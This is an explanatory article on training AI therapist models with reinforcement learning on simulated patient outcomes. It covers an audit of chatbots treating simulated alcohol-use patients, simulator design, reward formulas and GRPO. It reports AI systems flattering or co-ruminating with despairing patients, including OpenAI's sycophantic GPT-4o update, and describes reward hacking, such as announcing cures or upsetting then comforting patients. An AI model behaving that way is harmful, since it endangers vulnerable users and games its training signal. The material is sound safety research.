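# Training clinical dialogue models on simulated patient outcomes

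## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Training clinical dialogue models on simulated patient outcomes is a proposed way to make AI therapists safer. A clinical dialogue model is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation) trained or prompted to hold health conversations, here mostly therapy, emotional support or a first psychiatric interview. Under the proposal, the model would practise on simulated patients, which are also language models, each playing a patient from a written profile. Training would push the therapist model towards conduct that leaves the simulated patients better off.

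Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues proposed the idea in this form in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (February 2026). They suggest that simulation results such as "a decrease in patient hopelessness or the prevention of a suicide" could serve as the reward in training, with penalties for outcomes that lead to simulated harm. Developers could then train models to "prioritize clinical safety inherently". The suggestion takes up part of one paragraph on future work, which goes on to discuss AI tutors and customer service agents. The paper gives no formula for the reward, and Steenstra and colleagues did not train a model.

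They built a test in which four chatbot set-ups and two controls each treated simulated patients with alcohol use disorder over up to four weekly sessions. Two of the set-ups used ChatGPT, one used Gemini, and one was a "Psychologist" persona on the companion site Character.AI. The controls were a static booklet and a deliberately harmful agent. Each simulated patient has scores from 1 to 5 for inner states such as hopelessness. After each session, a language model writes an account of the patient's following week and determines whether anything bad happened in it, from quitting therapy to a simulated suicide. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because simulated patients dropped out or died before the rest. The test already produces the numbers needed for training, which is presumably why the proposal took only a few sentences.

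### Reinforcement learning in one exchange

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it to score higher. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the ordinary version, in which the company gives its model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

An example that Steenstra and colleagues use to explain their simulated patients can also introduce the vocabulary. A patient believes that nothing can help. When the therapist model suggests giving up alcohol completely, the patient model treats this as an impossible demand, raises its hopelessness score from 4 to 5, and answers with something like "Easier said than done". Now suppose that the conversation restarts from the same point, but the therapist model asks what happened when the patient last tried to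 cut down. The patient talks about it, and by the end of the session its hopelessness score has fallen to 3.

The therapist model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next message a probability based on the conversation so far. Each complete run of the conversation is a rollout. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. If the trainer defines it as the fall in hopelessness, the first rollout gets a reward of −1 (assuming the score stays at 5) and the second gets +1. The update then makes the question slightly more probable in similar situations and the demand for abstinence slightly less probable, without using any example of what a good therapist would have said.

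The policy π_θ(a | h) is the probability of sending message *a* after conversation history *h*, where θ are the model's adjustable parameters. Each rollout τ receives a reward R(τ). Training changes θ to raise the average of R(τ) over many patients and many rollouts.

Much of the reinforcement learning behind chatbots rewards each reply on its own. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google DeepMind project that trains a model on simulated medical consultations, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) treat this as a special case with one step, in which the prompt is the situation, the reply is the only action, and the reward arrives at once. Their own rollouts run to 60 messages, and the reward covers the whole encounter. They argue that scoring turn by turn cannot teach a model when to stop taking a history and start investigating, since no single message contains that decision. They also point out that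 the model never observes the patient's true condition and has to infer it from what the patient writes. A therapist model would likewise have to infer a patient's hopelessness score, because the score is held in the simulator, where only the trainer can read it.

An outcome reward measures what happens to the patient, as in the example. A process reward measures how well the clinician's side conducted the conversation. (In writing about reasoning models, "process reward" often means a score for each step of a model's reasoning.) The two rewards can disagree, since a therapist may follow good practice and still have a poor outcome, while a clumsy one may get a good outcome by luck. An outcome reward leaves the model to discover what works. This is useful but also dangerous, because what works on a simulator may have little to do with therapy. If a simulated patient's hopelessness fell whenever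 the therapist announced a cure, the model would learn to announce cures. Raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it, is called reward hacking.

### Why train on outcomes

Steenstra and colleagues argue that harm in therapy builds up over many turns, through repeated invalidation or the slow reinforcement of a patient's worst beliefs, and that the damage may show only after the session ends. In one of their transcripts from the Character.AI persona, a simulated patient compared depression to a flooded mine. The persona took up the image and kept suggesting ways to move through the water, while the patient's answers grew bleaker, until the patient denied having a self at all. In another excerpt, the persona went along with a simulated patient's picture of themselves as a broken tool, and the patient died by simulated suicide after the session.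 A filter for forbidden content would have passed several of the earlier replies, because each one, read alone, looks like a slightly odd attempt at empathy.

This is a good argument for scoring whole conversations but a weaker one for scoring outcomes, because a process reward can also cover a whole conversation. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward, with a language model grading each complete transcript against a clinical rubric. The case for scoring outcomes has to rest on another of Steenstra and colleagues' claims, that therapeutic harm is subjective. The same suggestion can encourage one patient and harm another, depending on what each already believes. A checklist for the clinician's side of the conversation will miss some of these differences unless its author foresaw them, whereas a measure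 taken from the patient would in principle detect them.

Reinforcement learning requires a model to try a great many replies, including bad ones (Liévin and colleagues generated 57,000 scenarios). No one could let a half-trained model do this with people at risk of suicide, but with simulated patients a terrible reply only wastes some computing time. Even for testing a finished model, Schmidgall and colleagues had psychiatrists play the patients, "to avoid exposing real patients to an unvalidated system".

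Steenstra and colleagues add that their simulation is useful even if its patients are not perfectly realistic, because a chatbot that feeds a simulated patient's delusion is capable of feeding delusions, and that is reason enough to keep it from the public. This seems right as a defence of testing, but it does not carry over to training. A crude simulated patient can be good enough for a test that only rules models out. Training, however, moves a model towards whatever the patient responds well to, so the simulator has to be right about what helps as well as what harms. In discussing evaluation, Steenstra and colleagues warn of "learning to the test", where developers tune a model to pass a safety benchmark while it stays capable of harm in new situations. Training on the simulator's outcomes would risk the same problem.

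A company with millions of real conversations can readily train a model on whether users liked its replies. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and also started "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check, and that the user ratings had probably made things worse. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour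 felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Engagement, the time and attention that users give a product, raises a similar worry. In an interview with Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the suicide-prevention psychologist Ursula Whiteside argued that chatbots keep people engaged by being validating and agreeable, and that with a suicidal user this can end in the chatbot helping to plan the suicide. Her argument is expert opinion, but there is also survey evidence that users' approval is weak evidence of quality. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers think the chatbots' tendency to flatter may partly explain that figure.

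A simpler alternative to training is to instruct the model to be a careful therapist. Steenstra and colleagues tried this with a prompt for motivational interviewing, an established counselling style for people who are unsure about changing. ChatGPT led to 362 simulated adverse outcomes with the prompt and 217 without it. Gemini led to 262 with the same prompt. There were fewer simulated suicides with the prompt, one under each prompted model compared with three under plain ChatGPT, but these numbers are too small to draw conclusions from. Prompting looks unreliable, which gives some reason to try changing the model itself.

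### How many people use chatbots this way, and what happens in a crisis

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 2025 figure corresponds to about 8.2 million young Americans and is close to the share who had received professional counselling (19.8%). Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a similar proportion for that age group, based on a survey in February. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for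 help with their mental health, rising to almost half among users in severe distress.

*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports much lower use in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those were also getting help elsewhere. Differences in wording and age probably explain part of the gap. Many teenagers who have asked ChatGPT what to do about a bad day would not call it mental health support, and RAND's sample runs up to age 21, with use more common at the older end. The American figures can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

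The most serious cases involve a tiny percentage of users, but that is still a large number of people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is over 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has the 900 million users the article cites.

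In *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had 25 models respond in 718 simulated crisis conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and a weighted list of criteria for a good reply. A panel of three language models then checked the replies against these lists. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had revised while looking at the criteria met 98.7%. Nix (2026) reported on the test in TIME, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

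The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those on de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Most of these failures were partial. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 5.5% offered none. The usual fault was vague or incomplete guidance.

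In one follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues showed each model a reply that met a criterion it had missed, and asked whether that reply or the original was the better one to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could tell which reply met the criterion once it saw the wording, but had not judged that reply the better message. Inability to tell the replies apart accounted for about 4%. The shortfall therefore seems to reflect the models' preferences more than their skill, and reinforcement learning can change preferences. They caution that the experiment does not explain why the original replies left things out or show that the clinicians' standard is right.

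Rein and colleagues also tried to find where conversations go wrong by having clinicians label safety turn by turn. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed reasonably well, at 0.64, when judging the final reply against specific criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn-by-turn measure. Anyone who tried to reward a therapist model message by message would have the same difficulty.

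But the test cannot measure whether a model's replies leave the user better off, because the user's lines were fixed in advance and don't change in response. A model earns marks for naming a crisis line, but that may not be enough to help a real person. ChatGPT recommended the American 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist or parents. She died by suicide in February 2025, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the line.

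### The training loop

Steenstra and colleagues' proposal would put a patient who responds in place of the fixed script, and would train on the response. Schmidgall and colleagues have already run a loop of this general shape for psychiatric intake, with a grade for the transcript where the patient's outcome would go. With outcomes, it has four steps:

1. Simulate. The policy talks with a simulated patient for a session or a series of sessions, and the trainer repeats the case several times to get different rollouts.
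2. Read the outcome. The trainer collects what the simulator recorded, such as hopelessness before and after, whether the patient quit, and any simulated relapse, self-harm or suicide in the week that followed.
3. Compute the reward. A formula turns those records into one number per rollout. Someone has to decide how many points of hopelessness a simulated suicide is worth, and Steenstra and colleagues leave this open.
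4. Update the model. An algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares rollouts of the same case with one another, makes the messages from the better ones more probable. The changed policy then goes back to step 1 and meets the next patient.

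## How a simulated patient gets better or worse

The loop works only if the simulated patient changes in response to what the therapist model writes. Steenstra and colleagues produce that change with prompts. They give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model a written profile of the patient and instructions to work through a fixed series of steps before each reply. The researchers chose Gemini for its reasoning ability and because its adjustable safety filters let the patients talk about suicide and drinking.

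### The fifteen patients

All 15 profiles describe people with alcohol use disorder. The five types of drinker come from an earlier statistical analysis of 1,484 people who had been dependent on alcohol in the past year. The largest group (31.5%) is young adults who began drinking early and have few other disorders. "Young antisocial" drinkers (21.1%) began very early and have antisocial traits, while "functional" drinkers (19.4%) began later and lead stable lives. The "intermediate familial" group (18.8%) has a family history of alcohol problems and often a mood disorder, and the "chronic severe" group (9.2%) has the most additional illness.

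Each type appears at three stages of readiness to change. A patient in "precontemplation" has no plans to drink less and may not see a problem. A patient in "contemplation" admits the problem but has not committed to doing anything about it, and a patient in "action" has already started doing something about it.

A profile gives the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and job, along with their drinking history, other diagnoses, housing, legal troubles and earlier treatment. A narrative description adds the patient's beliefs, such as that they are beyond help. The profile also sets a starting value for each of ten inner states. Steenstra and colleagues chose these values from published research on each type of drinker and stage of change.

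### From a message to a reply

In the example from the previous section, the therapist model suggests complete abstinence to a patient who believes that their suffering is permanent. The patient model handles the message in five steps:

1. Appraisal. The model weighs the message against the patient's beliefs, desires and intentions and the conversation so far. This patient takes the suggestion as an impossible demand, which confirms that they are bound to fail.
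2. State update. The model revises the ten scores, and hopelessness goes from 4 to 5.
3. Belief formation. The model writes a short explanation of the change from the patient's point of view: "The therapist ignored my struggle."
4. Emotion regulation. The model picks a goal for handling the feeling and a way of reaching it. This patient wants to keep control and does so by intellectualising. Another might change the subject, ruminate, vent or hide the feeling.
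5. Reply. The model writes what the patient says aloud, "Easier said than done..."

The fourth step means that a patient can sound wry or detached while their hopelessness is at its maximum, so a therapist model that takes the patient's words at face value will miss the hopelessness.

A language model writes all five steps as text while reasoning through its prompt. It chooses a score that seems plausible for the patient at that moment instead of calculating it from the appraisal with an equation, so it might raise the score from 4 to 5 on one run and leave it at 4 on another. The explanation in the third step comes after the number, so it may be a rationalisation. A clinician reading the log can still see the stated reason for every change and disagree with it.

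Updating the patient's scores before the patient replies is fairly new. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), by Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, presented SimPatient, an earlier system for training human counsellors. It tracked four states on a scale from 1 to 10: control, self-efficacy, awareness of one's own drinking, and the pull of alcohol's rewards. A separate copy of the language model scored each exchange after the patient had replied. In the newer simulator, the reply is supposed to follow from the updated scores.

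### The ten inner states

For each state, 1 means very low intensity and 5 very high. The last column gives the direction that would normally count as improvement.

| State | What it measures | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | Belief that the future is bleak and suffering permanent | Down |
| Negative core belief | Strength of beliefs such as "I am worthless" | Down |
| Preoccupation with drinking | How often thoughts of alcohol intrude | Down |
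| Self-efficacy | Confidence in being able to abstain and cope with triggers | Up |
| Distress tolerance | Ability to bear bad feelings without acting on impulse | Up |
| Craving | Strength of the urge to drink | Down |
| Motivation | Drive to take part in therapy and change | Up |
| Ambivalence about change | Conflict between changing and staying the same | Depends |
| Perceived burdensomeness | Sense of being a liability to other people | Down |
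| Thwarted belongingness | Sense of being cut off from other people | Down |

Whether more ambivalence is good or bad depends on where the patient started. Becoming ambivalent about drinking may be progress for a patient who saw nothing wrong with it, but may be the start of a relapse for one who had already stopped.

Steenstra and colleagues call the states "warning signs" and do not count every change for the worse as harm. Therapy can involve painful memories, and a patient may need to feel worse for a while. The scale is also coarse. The patient in the example reaches the top of the hopelessness scale after one clumsy suggestion, so the score can't reflect any further damage.

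### The week between sessions

After each session, a language model receives the profile, the current scores, the transcripts of this and earlier sessions, and a record of any earlier events. It writes the patient's journal entry about the following week and updates the ten scores again. It also selects any "plausible" adverse events from a list of ten. In one journal entry, a patient whose therapist had told them to go and enjoy their bottle reported doing so all week.

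For each adverse event, the model describes what happened and how much the patient blames the therapist, treatment in general, their own actions or outside circumstances. The next session starts from the updated scores, unless the patient has quit treatment or died by simulated suicide.

The simulated week began as a teaching device. When Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore interviewed counsellors and students about SimPatient, one counsellor suggested the patient might go on a bender between sessions to give the trainee a "curve ball". In SimPatient, the resulting event only shaped how the next conversation opened. In the newer simulator, the week produces the outcomes that the proposed training would depend on.

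The list of things that can go wrong builds on *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (2025), which drew on research into the risks of psychotherapy, interviews with clinical and legal experts, and diagnostic criteria. Steenstra and colleagues link each outcome to some of the inner states:

| Adverse outcomes | Linked states |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts; suicide attempt; death by suicide | Hopelessness, burdensomeness, belongingness |
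| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Negative core beliefs, hopelessness, distress tolerance |
| Relapse or heavier drinking; alcohol-seeking | Preoccupation with drinking, craving |
| Neglect of duties at work or home | Hopelessness |
| Quitting treatment | Hopelessness, ambivalence, low motivation, low self-efficacy |
| Shame and perceived stigma | Negative core beliefs |
| Worsening relationships | Negative core beliefs, hopelessness, belongingness |

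These links come from clinical theory and do not work as a formula. A simulated suicide means that a language model, given the patient's profile, scores and transcripts, rated suicide as plausible that week. Steenstra and colleagues did not fit a statistical model of risk to real deaths, so a hopelessness score of 5 does not correspond to a particular probability of death. The patient might survive if the same week were simulated again from the same transcript.

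Simulated patients also die far too often. Excluding those treated by the deliberately harmful agent, the audit covered 150 courses of treatment of at most four sessions each, and 13 ended in simulated suicide. That is nearly 9% in about a month, far more than any real alcohol service would see. One possible reason is that a language model asked to continue a bleak story writes a dramatic ending more often than one occurs in real life. The numbers can at best be used to compare therapist models, not to estimate how many real people would die.

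### What the audit found

Steenstra and colleagues ran 30 simulated courses of treatment in each of the six conditions, with more runs for the more common types of drinker. At each stage of readiness, young adults had three runs, the chronic severe group had one, and the other types had two each. This made 180 pairings of therapist and patient, each with four planned sessions, for a total of 720. A session could have up to 48 messages from each side, and patients could end it early without leaving treatment.

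"ChatGPT Basic" was instructed only on the length of its replies. "ChatGPT MI" and "Gemini MI" used the same prompt for motivational interviewing, which also contained steps for handling a crisis. The patient model read the booklet, an official American guide to drinking, one part at a time and wrote down the patient's thoughts about each part.

The harmful agent had instructions to evoke shame and never show empathy. All 30 of its patients quit after one session, so the other five conditions account for 339 of the 369 sessions that took place. Their results were:

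| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Simulated suicides | Psychological crises | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 217 | 3 | 7 | Improved |
| Gemini MI | 262 | 1 | 2 | Improved |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 | No clear change |
| ChatGPT MI | 362 | 1 | 12 | No clear change |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 | Declined |

A separate language model checked every patient message and recorded a psychological crisis when it found signs of lost contact with reality or severe dissociation. The recovery score comes from a questionnaire on substance use, self-care, relationships, outlook and material circumstances, which a language model filled in as the patient before each session.

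ChatGPT Basic had significantly fewer adverse outcomes than Character.AI and ChatGPT MI. Gemini MI also did significantly better than ChatGPT MI with the same prompt, so a prompt that works acceptably with one model may work badly with another. But the simulated patients also ran on a Gemini model, and models from the same family may interact more smoothly. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that language models respond more smoothly to one another than people would, although some of the simulated patients did complain about "therapy-speak".

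The suicide counts do not differ significantly. After the first session, there were as many simulated suicides under Character.AI as under the agent designed to do harm.

The totals for adverse outcomes are larger but harder to interpret. A simulated suicide counts the same as a week of increased shame. The totals also depend on how long patients stayed. The booklet's readers had the fewest adverse outcomes after the first session and the most by the end, partly because few of them quit.

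Adverse outcomes were common under every condition, and the five conditions in the table produced 1,598 of them over 339 sessions, or nearly five per session. The harmful agent, which told patients they were selfish and would never change, did worse than the others, but by less than one might expect. Judging from the regression results for the first session, the other conditions led to between 18% and 32% fewer adverse outcomes, and for ChatGPT MI the difference could be due to chance. Much of the simulated harm seems to come from the patient profiles and the language model's predictions about people with drinking problems, whatever the therapist says. A training process would have to separate the therapist's effect from these other causes.

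The audit also had no human therapist for comparison. When Steenstra and colleagues showed the results to clinicians, engineers and policy experts, they most often asked for a human baseline. Without one, nobody knows whether 217 adverse outcomes is more than a competent counsellor would have with these patients.

The motivational interviewing prompt made a clearer difference in crises. ChatGPT MI assessed the patient's risk significantly more often than ChatGPT Basic, and both prompted models did so more often than Character.AI. The prompted models were no more likely than ChatGPT Basic to try to calm the situation afterwards.

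### Co-rumination, and a therapist the patients liked

Steenstra and colleagues read the transcripts of the psychological crises and identified the main cause as co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over a problem and dwell on the bad feelings without discussing what might be done. The exchanges about the flooded mine and the broken tool, described in the previous section, are examples from Character.AI. In another, a simulated patient called their heart the engine of a "torture machine". The persona praised the metaphor, agreed that the machine was the patient's own mind, and added that it kept running because the patient was alive. The patient concluded from this that only death could stop the pain.

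Steenstra and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with whatever the user believes. The patient's inner states are useful here because a sycophantic reply can look like empathy. In one such session, the patient model's logged reasoning was "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness". A reward for warmth would have encouraged the therapist's reply, while a reward for reducing hopelessness would have penalized it.

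Language models wrote both sides of these conversations, and a clinician who reviewed some of the transcripts complained of a "metaphor argument" in which two AIs had become stuck in a loop. The patient model's tendency to use elaborate imagery may therefore be part of the cause, and a real patient might have changed the subject or logged off. The problem may not be specific to Character.AI either, since ChatGPT MI had almost as many psychological crises (12, compared with 13).

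Simulated patients liked the Character.AI persona. After each session, a language model filled in two questionnaires as the patient, rating the relationship with the therapist. On the longer one, the Working Alliance Inventory, Character.AI scored 56 points above the harmful agent after the first session, while the other three chatbots scored 31 to 38 points above it. Character.AI also scored highest on the shorter one. Yet it had the most psychological crises, tied for the most simulated suicides and brought no clear improvement in recovery. Its total number of adverse outcomes was middling, so the evidence against it is mainly the crises and the flat recovery scores. One clinician recognised the pattern from early in their own career, when clients had liked them but done poorly.

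This gives some support for rewarding outcomes rather than ratings. The two diverged in this simulator even though a language model writes both. If the trainer had used the alliance questionnaire as the reward, the model would have been trained to imitate the persona's manner.

### Patient-Psi, a patient who stays the same

Many simulated patients have no way of getting better or worse. Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, built theirs so that trainees could practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and beliefs that keep a person distressed. A CBT therapist draws up a case formulation, a kind of map that connects a patient's beliefs to their reactions. Each of the 106 Patient-Psi profiles is one of these maps, with eight parts:

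- the relevant history
- core beliefs, such as being unlovable
- intermediate beliefs, the rules and assumptions that follow from the core beliefs
- coping strategies
- a situation that sets off the trouble
- the automatic thoughts that it triggers
- the resulting emotions
- the resulting behaviour

Two clinical psychologists wrote the profiles, taking inspiration from summaries of real therapy transcripts. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then played the patient in one of six conversational styles, including reserved, upset and eager to please. The trainee talked with the patient, tried to reconstruct the map, and compared their version with the original.

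The map has to stay fixed because it is the answer key. The model is prompted to reveal deeper concerns gradually but remain consistent with the profile throughout. The simulation has no scores to update and does not cover the week after the session. A patient may sound relieved or offended, but the profile is the same whether the session was excellent or harmful.

The profiles explain why a patient thinks as they do in more detail than a hopelessness score does, and researchers still use them. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) compares its own method with a version of the design adapted to patients with cognitive impairments, for which GPT-5 wrote new maps. The original set has an obvious gap for training on suicide risk. Wang and colleagues sorted core beliefs into 19 categories, and none of the 106 profiles includes "I don't deserve to live".

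Training a therapist model on these patients would require adding an outcome or taking the reward from somewhere else. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on what the therapist says. It expands the 106 profiles to 13,093 for reinforcement learning and uses a language model, called a judge model, to grade the therapist's CBT skills and safety against written criteria.

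## Turning simulated outcomes into a reward

After a simulated course of treatment, the trainer has to turn ten scores for every turn and a list of what went wrong each week into one number. Steenstra and colleagues leave the formula open, so the one below is only an illustration of the kind of reward they describe:

R = a(H_start − H_end) − b·[suicide] − c·[other harms]

- R is the reward for one rollout, here a whole course of up to four weekly sessions.
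- H_start and H_end are the patient's hopelessness scores, from 1 to 5, before the first session and after the last simulated week.
- [suicide] is 1 if the patient died by simulated suicide and 0 if not.
- [other harms] is the number of other adverse outcomes during the course, such as a relapse or a week of increased shame.
- a, b and c are positive weights that the trainer chooses.

Suppose a is 1, b is 100 and c is 0.1. A patient whose hopelessness falls from 4 to 2, with ten other harms, gives a reward of 2 − 1 = 1. A patient whose hopelessness rises from 4 to 5 and who dies by simulated suicide after six other harms gives −1 − 100 − 0.6 = −101.6. The formula could include the other inner states, but each would need its own weight.

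### Rewarding each turn

The simulator updates hopelessness after every message from the therapist model, so the trainer could also reward each fall as it happens. If the score goes from 4 to 5, then to 4, then to 3, the rewards are −1, +1 and +1. They add up to 1, which is also the starting score minus the final one. This works for any number of turns:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

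Every score between the first and the last occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. (The sum has to include the changes during the simulated weeks as well.)

The cancellation requires the trainer to penalize a rise in hopelessness as much as it rewards an equal fall. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no matching penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. If the trainer rewarded falls in hopelessness and ignored rises, a therapist model could similarly collect rewards by repeatedly upsetting the patient and then comforting them.

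Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The method gives every situation a number called its potential and rewards the change in potential from one step to the next. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the task. In the illustrative formula, the potential would be −a times the hopelessness score. This guarantee depends on the potential having the same value at the end of every rollout, but the hopelessness score does not. The trainer therefore has to spread the hopelessness term over the turns and drop it from the reward at the end. Including it in both places would count every fall in hopelessness twice, which amounts to doubling a.

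Per-turn rewards are useful because a four-session course can contain 192 messages from the therapist model, and a single number at the end doesn't show which message made the difference. If hopelessness jumps right after a demand for abstinence, the trainer can attribute the jump to that demand. It is unclear how much this would speed up training. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning mostly come from grid worlds and other simple systems. The turn-by-turn scores are also a language model's guesses, so some of the jumps will be noise.

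### How GRPO compares rollouts

Once each rollout has a reward, an algorithm has to decide which ones to reinforce. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a language model on mathematics problems. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm converts each attempt's reward into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

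Training makes messages more probable if they come from rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable if they come from rollouts with a negative advantage. For example, if the policy treats the same simulated patient four times and receives rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The patient improved in both rollouts with a reward of 1, but the model learns nothing from them because their rewards equal the group mean.

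Older methods usually train a second large model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computation. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

In the basic version, every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy opening message is reinforced if the conversation ends well. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step and credits each word with the total from the steps that follow. That would suit per-turn rewards for hopelessness, but the algorithm subtracts the group's average step reward from every step, so the rewards no longer add up to the start-to-end change. If hopelessness falls by 0.05 per turn on average, a 40-turn conversation loses 2 points and a 10-turn conversation loses 0.5. Two conversations that helped the patient equally would therefore get different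 advantages if one was longer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when a group's rewards are close together, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out. A one-point fall in hopelessness would produce a large advantage if no other score in the group changed. If all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero. This could happen often with a five-point scale, especially if the trainer scores only one session at a time.

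*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem. For therapy, 64 rollouts of four full sessions would require up to 24,576 messages for one patient, counting both sides, so groups of eight are more practical.

### Simulated suicides are rare

Under each of the two therapist models with the motivational interviewing prompt, 1 in 30 simulated patients died by suicide during the audit. If each rollout has this chance of ending in a simulated suicide, a group of eight has a (29/30)⁸, or about 76%, chance of containing none. In those groups the suicide term is zero for every rollout and stays zero after the algorithm subtracts the mean, so the model learns nothing from it, however large b is.

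A group would need 89 rollouts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one simulated suicide. Successful training makes suicides rarer, and if the rate falls to 1 in 300, 97% of groups of eight will contain none. A more realistic simulator would also make them rarer, since the simulated patients die far more often than real ones. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain a suicide for the model to learn from directly.

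In most groups, then, the training signal would come from the hopelessness score and the other harms, so the model would mostly learn to lower hopelessness, whatever the weight on suicide.

The trainer could use more high-risk patients, for whom a simulated suicide is less rare. It could also simulate the week after a session many times from the same transcript and use the proportion of weeks that end in suicide. This takes much less computation than repeating the sessions and would remove some of the random variation.

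A group that does contain a simulated suicide has the opposite problem. In a hypothetical example that leaves out the other harms, seven of eight patients survive, with rewards of 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1 from changes in hopelessness, and the eighth dies, with a reward of −100. The third column of the table shows the advantages under ordinary GRPO.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
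|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness falls by 2 | 2 | +0.42 | +2.11 |
| Hopelessness rises by 1 | −1 | +0.33 | −1.35 |
| Simulated suicide | −100 | −2.64 | −3.22 |

When one rollout in a group ends in suicide and gets a reward of −100, ordinary GRPO reinforces a conversation that made the patient more hopeless almost as strongly as the best one, because the difference between their rewards is small compared with −100. Raising the penalty b to 1,000 hardly changes the advantage of the rollout that ended in suicide, which can't go below about −2.65 in a group of eight, and it makes the advantages of the other seven even more similar. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that when a trainer adds several rewards together before normalising, the one with the largest scale can dominate.

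One remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does. The last column of the table shows the result with equal weights for hopelessness and suicide, leaving out GDPO's final rescaling across the whole batch. The conversation that made the patient more hopeless now has a clearly negative advantage. GDPO generally did better than ordinary GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, and it should help here too. But normalisation removes the original units, so the trainer can no longer set the weights so that one simulated suicide counts as much as 100 points of hopelessness. The method also doesn't help with the 76% of groups without a suicide.

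### How many other harms is a suicide worth?

The audit's totals show how much the comparison depends on the weights. ChatGPT Basic had 217 adverse outcomes, including 3 simulated suicides, and ChatGPT MI had 362, including 1 simulated suicide. If every adverse outcome counts equally, ChatGPT Basic is clearly better.

If each suicide's weight increases by w, the scores, where lower is better, become 217 + 3w for ChatGPT Basic and 362 + w for ChatGPT MI. They are equal when w = 72.5.

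| Extra weight per suicide | ChatGPT Basic | ChatGPT MI | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 217 | 362 | ChatGPT Basic |
| 50 | 367 | 412 | ChatGPT Basic |
| 72.5 | 434.5 | 434.5 | Equal |
| 100 | 517 | 462 | ChatGPT MI |

In terms of the illustrative formula, and ignoring hopelessness, ChatGPT MI comes out ahead once b is more than 73.5 times c.

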